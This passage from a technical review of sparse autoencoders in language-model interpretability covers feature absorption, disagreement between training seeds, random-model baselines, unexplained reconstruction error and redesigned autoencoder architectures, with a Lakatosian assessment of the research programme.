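Adam Shai replied that this did not sound very different from the second wave, and that he could rewrite much of Sharkey's case for it as a case for decomposing activations. He also asked whether it matters to working researchers whether the field has no paradigm or a poor one, and Sharkey answered that it probably didn't matter much for what they should do. Another commenter objected that Sharkey's history left out most research on explainable AI, where other methods had already shown the same weaknesses, and called the failure of the latents unsurprising.

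Lakatos regarded a feeling of crisis as a matter of psychology and gave it less weight than Kuhn did. He thought that successful programmes also have plenty of anomalies, and that researchers reasonably set many of them aside. On his account, whether SAE research is degenerating depends on how researchers respond to Sharkey's list, not on its length.

### Three questions for any revision

The same questions apply to a new activation function, a new kind of dictionary or a new use for SAEs:

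1. What does the revision predict that the earlier version did not, and did its designers already use that fact? A design that removes shrinkage, for example, repairs a known fault. It makes a new prediction if it also implies that steering with the corrected strengths will produce effects that the old ones got wrong.

2. Has anyone confirmed the prediction, and does a simpler method do as well? If researchers defend an SAE purely as a tool, the prediction should concern its performance on a named task. A success that a linear probe would match gives little reason to prefer the SAE.

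3. Does the revision follow from the hard core, and does it leave fewer problems than before? A design based on the idea that only a few concepts are active at once fits the programme's plan. One that researchers chose because it raised a single score, and that causes a new fault elsewhere, is a patch.

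## Do the learned features correspond to anything in the model?

If features are a model's real units, dictionaries of different sizes and from different training runs should agree, but most of those that researchers have compared do not. Latents also fail to activate in some cases that their descriptions cover, and several standard scores change little when part of the SAE or the whole language model is random. These results have more than one possible explanation, and they don't all support the same one.

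### Feature splitting

In an early case of feature splitting, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, it split into three narrower latents for letters, digits and encoded text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fires on tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens beginning with a capital "L".

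Splitting of this kind does little harm in practice. Someone who wants to catch every L can use both latents, and someone who wants only the capitals can use just one. But it makes it hard to say how many features a model has, because a larger dictionary can always split them further.

### Absorption in the first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues also found a more serious kind of splitting, using a task with an obvious right answer. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, then searched Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, for the latent closest to each probe. They usually found an obvious candidate, but no SAE classified first letters as well as the probes did. The latents in very sparse SAEs were usually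 right when they fired but missed many words, while those in less sparse SAEs caught more words but also fired on more words that didn't start with the letter.

One latent in layer 3 seems to detect words that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. A latent for variants of "short" fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). This is about a fifth of the first latent's similarity, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

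To check that the model uses this contribution, the team switched off latents one at a time. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other. When they repeated the test after removing the part of that latent along the probe's direction, the large effect disappeared. The SAE had therefore put information about the first letter into a latent that appears to be about one word.

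Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. Someone who assumed that a word doesn't start with S because the main latent didn't fire would sometimes be wrong, and couldn't tell this from the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. The same mistake would matter more with a latent meant to detect every case of deception.

### Why training rewards absorption

Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **h** the direction for "short". Both have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. On the token "short", both features are present at strength 1, so the activation is **s** + **h**.

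An SAE with a separate latent for each feature sets both strengths to 1. It rebuilds the activation exactly, and the strengths add up to 2.

An SAE with absorption keeps **s** as the direction of the first latent but gives the second the direction (**s** + **h**)/√2, where dividing by √2 keeps the length at one. On "short", only the second latent fires, at strength √2:

√2 × (**s** + **h**)/√2 = **s** + **h**

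This is also exact, but the strengths now add up to only about 1.41. If λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty, the loss is about 0.59λ lower whenever "short" appears, so training favours the distortion.

The encoder can easily produce this pattern. If the row for the first latent is **s** − **h**, its dot product with the activation of another S word, **s**, is 1. Its dot product with the activation of "short", **s** + **h**, is 1 − 1 = 0, so the latent does not activate on "short".

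Chanin and colleagues prove more generally that every increase in absorption lowers the loss. They measure absorption with δ, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and let the second latent's direction grow longer than one. The penalty on "short" is then 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises. If all directions must have length one, the penalty is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls as δ rises, from 2 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1.

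The team confirmed this with artificial data containing four features at right angles. An SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one could occur only alongside another. Absorption can therefore happen even if a model represents concepts as directions, with only a few active at once. It also appeared in an SAE that limits how many latents can fire instead of penalising how strongly they fire, because representing two features with one latent allows another latent to fire within the limit.

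### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues define the absorption rate as the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. If the probe correctly classified 1,000 S words and the SAE had absorbed the letter in 50 of them, the rate would be 5%. A token counts as absorbed if all the main latents for the letter are inactive and one other latent, whose direction overlaps with the probe's, affects the model's answer far more than the rest.

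Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption rates varied widely between letters and were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. This weakens the hope that larger dictionaries would approach full coverage, since a larger dictionary can capture more concepts but track each one less reliably.

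The measure probably understates absorption, because it excludes tokens where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by later layers the model has already copied the letter to the position where it will answer. The rates are for spelling and may differ for concepts that overlap less neatly with particular words. Several later designs try to prevent absorption.

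### Are larger dictionaries closer to the truth?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A unit is atomic if it cannot be broken into smaller units.

Stitching tests whether an SAE is complete by adding latents to it from a larger SAE. If a added latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing something. A latent that duplicates what the smaller SAE already represents usually makes the reconstruction worse, because the same information is counted twice. In SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one, which had 768. One of the 657 fires on "make sure". The smaller SAE's average error was 3.29 on inputs where that latent was active and 2.70 on others,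 a much wider gap than in the larger SAE.

Small dictionaries are unsurprisingly incomplete, but the results on atomicity are more damaging because they suggest that larger dictionaries also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent a blue square by activating one latent for blue and one for square. An SAE with nine can have a latent for each combination, so it needs to activate only one. The sparsity penalty favours the combined latents for the same reason that it favours absorption, which would explain the composed features that Anders and co-workers found in toy models.

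Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE reconstructed 49,152 latent directions from 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with E. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

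The meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so "Einstein" may contain something its listed parts leave out. The breakdown comes from another SAE, which may have distortions of its own, and it does not show that the model builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and recommend either looking for them by other methods or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. They studied only two language models and none of the largest SAEs.

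### Different random seeds

Uniqueness is easier to test. SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If there is a single correct dictionary and training finds it, changing the seed should change only the order of the latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximise average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared between two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the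 figure was 30%. When they compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. So an SAE can lack an interpretable latent just because its training started from different weights.

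The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and greater after longer training. ReLU SAEs, trained with the penalty on activation strengths, agreed more than TopK SAEs, the k-sparse design that Gao and colleagues used on GPT-4. This helps to explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU SAEs, had found over 90% of latents shared. One of them, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that training was robust even though the two runs it compared used different samples of text as well as different seeds. SAEs that agree can still be wrong, because if the penalty favours absorption, separate training runs may well produce the same error.

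Low overlap can also exaggerate how much two SAEs disagree. Suppose one SAE has four latents along the axes of a four-dimensional space, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). Another has four latents at right angles to one another, with directions such as (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½). Every latent in one has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every latent in the other, so none would count as shared, even though both sets span the same space.

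Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another training run, across several models, layers, dictionary sizes and SAE designs. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in text. Using artificial data, they also showed that SAEs can recover the space a feature occupies but divide it into different latents on each run. Disagreement between seeds therefore matters less for a model's main behaviour than Paulo and Belrose's percentages might suggest, but it remains a problem for anyone who treats an individual latent as a unit.

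More training data may not make SAE features reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

### Recovering features that are known to exist

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's features, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. The researchers then trained four kinds of SAE with the best possible settings, using 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data.

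In one version, where all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three newer designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features, so a lack of information doesn't explain why the other SAEs failed.

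In the second version, some features were far more common than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the 3,200 features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE can rebuild activations fairly well without finding the right directions, because when thousands of directions share 100 dimensions, many different combinations add up to nearly the same vector.

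Korznikov and colleagues expect real activations to be harder for sparse autoencoders than the artificial data, because real concepts tend to occur together and the artificial features occurred independently. TopK also did best on a separate artificial dataset with correlated features, but it had no similar advantage in their tests on real models.

### Random language models

An SAE score that measures what a language model has learned should drop when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models, on the same models before training, and on copies with their weights replaced by random numbers of similar size. As a control, they also gave the trained models a new random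 input vector each time a token appeared.

SAEs on random models scored about as well on auto-interpretation as SAEs on trained models in many settings, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores for random and trained models were often similar too. The gap between them was wider for small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that auto-interpretation could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

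One likely reason is that a random model still processes the same word consistently. A latent that fires on a single word is easy to describe, and the description will predict its activity well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if later latents represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it was generally lower and did not grow in the same way. So SAEs do find something different in trained models, but the auto-interpretation score largely does not reflect the difference.

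### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random instead. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder**: the latents' directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder**: the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder**: the encoder's directions are random, so training can adjust only the thresholds at which latents fire and the decoder.

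They measured explained variance and also tested whether a single latent could identify a concept such as the topic of a news story, where guessing would score 0.50. The editing test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160:

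| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The team's headline comparison, including the 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did this well on all of them. The frozen decoder came closest on probing but was much worse at editing. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and they explained more variance in all 30.

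The baselines are also only partly random. In the first two, the encoder trains normally, so the SAE still learns when each latent should fire, which is what interpretability and probing scores depend on. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. The soft-frozen decoder can also move well away from its random starting directions. If **r** is a starting direction and **f** is a useful direction at right angles to it, the direction 0.8**r** + 0.6**f** satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with **f**.

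Korznikov and colleagues partly answer this last objection by tightening the limit to 0.95, which reduces the greatest possible similarity with **f** to about 0.31. Probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68. An SAE therefore seems able to score well on these tests without finding the right directions, perhaps because a few of its 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance. The team presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

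### Three possible conclusions

The disagreements between seeds and dictionary sizes are consistent with the view that models have no true units for an SAE to find, but they don't establish it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima in SAE training, which are solutions that small adjustments cannot improve. Different runs could therefore reach different solutions even if one correct dictionary existed. The recurring subspaces in Gerasimov and colleagues' study also suggest that models have some stable structure, though its natural units may be larger than single directions.

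Another possibility is that true units exist and SAEs miss them. This has happened in artificial data where researchers had put the features in themselves. The first-letter experiments are good evidence that it also happens in real models, at least for spelling, but they don't show that every concept corresponds to a definite feature.

The last, that the usual metrics cannot show whether SAEs have found the true units, has the strongest support and is compatible with either of the others. It also weakens some of the early evidence, because interpretability scores show only that people can describe latents, not that the model computes with them. Experiments that change a latent and observe the effect, such as Bricken and colleagues' removal of the Arabic latent, are better evidence of use. But the editing results suggest that even successful interventions need to be compared with random directions.

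In Lakatos's terms, the strong core predicts that SAE dictionaries will agree across seeds and sizes, which current ones mostly do not. Its defenders can reasonably blame the sparsity penalty, which belongs to the protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. That defence would count as progress if a new training method, designed for some other purpose, produced dictionaries that did agree.

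## How much of the model does a sparse autoencoder leave unexplained?

An SAE would leave out part of the model even if every latent matched a real feature, because its reconstruction never quite equals the original activation. To measure how much the missing part matters, researchers usually run a splice test, in which they replace the activation with the reconstruction and record how much worse the model predicts the next token. Bricken and colleagues did this with their one-layer model. The choice of baseline strongly affects how bad the result looks.

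### Why a score of 98% can hide a large loss

Bricken and colleagues compared the rise in loss from using the SAE's reconstruction with the rise from setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a very poor reconstruction scores well. By this measure, their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss. They prefer to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does when it runs on the reconstruction. For the same SAE, the answer was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

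Both figures can be true. Suppose a model's loss is 2 when intact, 12 with the activations zeroed and 2.18 with the SAE in place. The share recovered is 1 − 0.18/10, or 98.2%. But if lowering the loss from 2.18 to 2 takes ten times as much computing power, the model with the SAE has the same loss as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Two models with the same average loss may fail at different tasks, so the 10% figure is only a rough guide to lost ability.

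Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the studies zero different parts of the model. Bricken and colleagues, whose main dictionary recovered 79% in the one-layer model, zeroed the output of a single layer. Gao and colleagues zeroed everything GPT-4 had computed by a point five-sixths of the way through, which makes a high score much easier to get. Their 10% figure is also for one SAE at one layer, and errors could accumulate if researchers spliced in SAEs at many layers.

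Explained variance can mislead because it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of its effect on the output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE in which 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Replacing the activations along that direction with those from other inputs, at tokens after the first, barely changed the model's output. If such a direction carried 90% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructed only that direction would have an explained variance of 0.9 but lose most of the information that affects the model's output.

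The missing part also complicates steering. If researchers change a latent and insert the new reconstruction, they change the latent and delete the reconstruction error at the same time. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, describe an edit that avoids this by adding only the difference to the original activation:

x′ = x + W_d(f′ − f)

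Here f and f′ are the latent strengths before and after the change. The test keeps the error in place, which isolates the latent's effect but leaves the error unexplained. Circuit diagrams made from latents often include the error as a separate node for the same reason.

### Are the errors worse than random ones?

Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 Small with random points at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more, so he called SAE errors pathological. This suggested that SAEs tend to miss what the model relies on most.

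Random points may be too easy a comparison, as Gurnee recognised. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If half of a model's dimensions had no effect on its output, about half of a random error's squared length would fall in those dimensions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore generated pairs of artificial activations with the same average and correlations as real ones, and used the difference between each pair as the direction of the error. They also tried differences between pairs of real activations.

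Lee and Heimersheim replicated Gurnee's result with uniformly random errors, but the gap mostly closed with the more realistic errors. It almost disappeared at layer 6, although results varied between layers and they could not explain why. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports their conclusion with a different test, which moves an activation towards a target in small steps and records when the effect on the model suddenly grows. This jump came at about step 41.1 for real targets, 41.5 for SAE reconstructions of those targets and 52.5 for random targets.

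SAE errors therefore seem to do about as much harm as other realistic errors of the same size. That is better than Gurnee feared, but the errors can still be large enough to be harmful, as in GPT-4.

### Dark matter

Larger dictionaries should reduce the error, and they do, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs, measured as a fraction of the variance. One term shrinks as the number of latents grows. The other depends only on k, the number of latents active on each token:

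exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For k = 128, this second term is about 0.18, while the first has fallen to about 0.055 at 16 million latents. If the formula holds at larger sizes, even an unlimited dictionary would leave about 18% of the variance unexplained. Letting 128 latents fire instead of 32 lowers the second term only from 0.20 to about 0.18. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain noise or other structure that SAEs cannot easily model.

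Researchers call this unexplained part dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it in 329 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation. They call the part of the error that the map predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". The maps accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and typically about half. A linear map could not predict random errors, so the SAEs must be consistently missing some parts of the activation space. The maps do not explain those parts, because their weights are not tied to concepts.

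Shrinkage does not account for this result. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but if the map were only correcting their length, its predictions would point in the same direction as the activations. The cosine similarity between the predictions and the activations was only about 0.5.

In the middle layers that the team studied most closely, linear error fell as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. Suppose an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, with 15% linear and 15% nonlinear. If a larger SAE cuts the linear part to 5% and the nonlinear part stays the same, the total falls to 20%, three-quarters of it nonlinear. Nonlinear error may also have fallen in some other layers, but the team had too few SAEs to be sure. Larger SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

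Engels and colleagues suspect that linear error contains features that a larger SAE could still learn and that nonlinear error mostly does not. To test this, they trained new SAEs on each part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on auto-interpretation. These small differences support the distinction only modestly. Both linear and nonlinear error raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

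### Rare concepts and weak encoders

Evan Anders and Joseph Bloom suggest several possible causes of the error in a 2024 post, *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*. Researchers may be training SAEs badly or allowing too few latents to fire, part of the signal may be dense, or the basic assumptions behind SAEs may be wrong. Allowing more latents to fire reduces the error but can also make an SAE recover fewer of the true features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test on an artificial dataset with 128 known features, where TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 latents active but 23.4% with 50.

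If the missing features are rare concepts, the error should shrink as dictionaries grow, and the new latents should respond to rarer concepts. Both happen to some extent, since linear error shrinks and Templeton and colleagues' larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that training on specially selected data helps SAEs capture rare concepts. But rare concepts are a poor explanation for nonlinear error that stays the same size as the dictionary grows.

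The error could also arise because the encoder chooses the wrong latents or strengths, even though the dictionary is good. If so, a slower method that searches for the best combination on each token should remove much of the error. Engels and colleagues tried this with gradient pursuit, keeping the dictionary and the number of active latents the same. It reduced the unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left nonlinear error almost unchanged. The encoder therefore seems to be a minor cause, at least for the Gemma 2 9B SAEs they tested.

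### Features with more than one dimension

An SAE gives each latent a single direction, but some concepts may need several. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into simpler features that either vary independently or never occur together. A location, for example, could be split into latitude and longitude, which can vary independently. Days of the week arranged in a circle are harder to split, because a day's position on one axis limits its position on the other.

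The researchers searched for such features by grouping SAE latents that point in similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructs. They found circles for days, months and years in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. Mistral solved 31 of 49 problems such as finding the day two days after Monday, and 125 of 144 similar problems with months. When the researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation with its average, the answer shifted towards the one for the new day. In early layers this worked almost as well as swapping in the whole activation from a problem about that day.

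These experiments are good evidence that models use the circles, but it is unclear how common such features are. The GPT-2 circles came from three of 1,000 groups, and Engels and colleagues do not know why they found so few interpretable ones. Researchers also still disagree about what the circles are, because Shi and colleagues say a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional features.

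A circle is expensive for an SAE to represent. If only one latent can fire at a time, rebuilding every point to within 10% of the radius takes 32 evenly spaced directions, and getting to within 1% takes 315. If two can fire, three directions 120 degrees apart are enough to rebuild every point exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. A feature that fills part of a d-dimensional space, rebuilt with at most k latents where k is less than d, needs at least

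C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions. Here t is the length of the feature's vector, ε is the largest error allowed and C is a constant. With four dimensions and one active latent, the exponent is 3, so cutting the error to a tenth multiplies this minimum by 1,000. They also prove that the usual penalty on latent strengths can favour extra directions even when a few would suffice.

Latents spent on a circle are not available for anything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a competition. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature falls as n^−β when it has n latents. An extra latent on the curve then gains an amount proportional to n^−(1+β), while one for the next rare feature, the D-th, gains an amount proportional to D^−(1+α).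 Training should balance the two gains. If β is smaller than α, the curve takes a growing share of the latents, and the number of features found grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

where N is the size of the dictionary. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, ten times as many latents find only about 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. If they do, many nearly parallel latents should cover common curved features while much rarer features go missing. One reason to doubt that they do is that SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra latents when the distance from the centre of an artificial circle or sphere also varied. The circles in GPT-2 vary in radius too, and Engels and colleagues think they are better described as cones.

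### Dense latents

Some information matters on nearly every token, such as how far the model has got through a sentence. An SAE that can activate only a few latents per token must use some of them for this information or leave it out. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. It learned far fewer dense latents than the original SAE. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, which suggests that the dense latents reflect something in the model.

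Some of these latents track position in the text, others seem to track its current topic, and others help control the model's confidence in its next prediction. They often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to cover both directions along a line.

These results show that models contain dense signals, but not how much of the error comes from them. If much of it does, giving the dense signals their own channel, with no limit on how often it is active, should sharply reduce the error at the same L0. The linear error is some indirect evidence that much of it does, since it suggests that SAEs consistently miss whole subspaces. Engels, Smith and Tegmark suggest adding a small dense channel for this reason.

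An SAE's latents can be misleading even when it reconstructs a signal perfectly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many dictionaries can reconstruct a signal along a single direction **v** without error. For example, two latents can do so if their directions tilt away from **v** by the same angle on opposite sides, so that their sideways parts cancel. At 80 degrees, each latent must fire at about 2.9 times the strength of the signal, and removing one of them leaves a squared error about 8.3 times as large as removing both.

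### Which causes fit the hard core?

Errors caused by rare concepts or weak encoders don't challenge the programme's hard core. Researchers can respond to them with larger dictionaries, better training data or better encoders, which all belong to the protective belt.

Dense signals conflict with the assumption that only a few concepts are active at once. Researchers could apply the assumption only to the rest of the activation. Sun and colleagues found few dense latents after they removed the dense directions, which gives some reason to do so. In Lakatos's terms, narrowing the assumption this way is a retreat unless it also leads to a new prediction that succeeds, such as that a separate channel for dense signals will make the remaining latents more reliable.

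Features with several dimensions contradict the assumption that every concept is a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues replace directions with small subspaces, with some success. By grouping SAE latents, they found circular features that affect the model's answers to calendar problems, which were not used in training the SAE. The result was partly expected, because earlier researchers had found circles in small models trained on similar arithmetic.

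Nonlinear error is the hardest kind to trace to a source. If it comes from the model, part of each activation may not be a sum of sparse features, whether those features are directions or subspaces. But some of it may come from the SAE, because it is partly a function of the SAE's output. Engels, Smith and Tegmark found that a linear probe could predict an activation's squared length almost perfectly, as they would expect if the activation were a sum of nearly perpendicular features. Linear probes were much worse at predicting the squared length of the nonlinear error.

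## Did the redesigned autoencoders solve the problems or only move them?

Researchers have redesigned the SAE in response to most of the faults described so far, and several redesigns clearly reduced the fault they targeted. It is harder to show that the redesigns brought latents closer to the features a model uses, partly because the tests for that have proved unreliable.

### Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

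Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, removed shrinkage, the sparsity penalty's side effect on latent strengths, by computing two numbers for each latent:

f_i(x) = 1[π_i(x) > 0] × ReLU(r_i(x))

The gate value π_i decides whether latent i fires, and r_i sets how strongly. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate:

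L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(ReLU(π_1) + … + ReLU(π_m)) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

Here x̂_gate is a second reconstruction, made from the positive gate values with a frozen copy of the decoder. Without it, the autoencoder could not learn when to open a gate, because a gate is either on or off and small adjustments usually don't change its output.

On models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for a similar reconstruction. The second reconstruction adds up to 50% more compute to each training step, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to keep the comparison fair. Scaling the shrunken strengths back up would take less compute, but they report that this is not enough, because the penalty also leads the SAE to learn worse directions. In a small double-blind study, human raters found the Gated SAEs' latents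 about as interpretable as ordinary ones.

Gao and colleagues' TopK design removes the cause of shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest latents. But it uses k latents on every token, whether the token is simple or complicated. BatchTopK instead applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens. Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, with latent strengths of 5, 4, 3 and 1 on the first and 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 on the second. TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 2 and 0.5 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are 5, 4 and 3 on the first token and 2 on the second. Whether a latent is active therefore depends on the other tokens in the batch, so researchers switch to a fixed threshold after training.

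JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. A latent outputs its full strength above the threshold and zero below it. A Gated SAE that computes each latent's gate and magnitude from the same encoder direction computes the same kind of function, so the designs differ mainly in how researchers train them. JumpReLU training usually penalises the number of active latents rather than their strengths, so the penalty doesn't shrink the strengths of latents that stay active.

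The redesigns improved reconstruction more clearly than they improved the dictionaries of features. In Paulo and Belrose's study, TopK SAEs trained from different random seeds had fewer features in common than ReLU SAEs did. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known, and BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered far fewer of those features than TopK.

### End-to-end training

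Reconstruction error counts a mistake in a direction the model ignores as heavily as one in a direction it relies on. End-to-end training, introduced in 2024, addresses this by replacing the reconstruction term with a measure of how much the SAE changes the model's predictions:

L(x) = KL(y, ŷ) + λ(f_1(x) + … + f_m(x))

Here y is the model's original set of next-token probabilities, and ŷ is the set it gives with the SAE's reconstruction in place. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The study that introduced the method reported that these SAEs preserved more of the model's performance with fewer active latents and were no less interpretable.

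The formula also creates a new problem, because x̂ no longer has to resemble x. The SAE could lead later layers to the right prediction by a route the model does not normally take. One variant therefore adds a penalty for changing the activations in later layers. End-to-end training also optimises the SAE for the splice test, so a good score on that test is no longer use-novel evidence.

### A penalty on latents that fire too often

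A penalty on the number of active latents controls only the average. One latent that fires on 10% of tokens costs as much as ten that each fire on 1%. In the March 2025 post that announced Google DeepMind's cutback, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both develop latents that fire on a large share of tokens and often seem uninterpretable. They added a term that grows with the square of a latent's frequency, which makes the penalty proportional to

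(p_1 + p_1²/p_0) + … + (p_m + p_m²/p_0)

where p_i is the share of tokens on which latent i fires and p_0 is the frequency at which the squared term becomes as large as the ordinary one.

They tested this on SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty largely eliminated high-frequency latents but made reconstruction slightly worse. The usual average of interpretability scores showed no clear pattern. When the team gave more weight to latents that fire more often, the new SAEs tended to score better than standard JumpReLU ones, although Gated SAEs did best at low L0.

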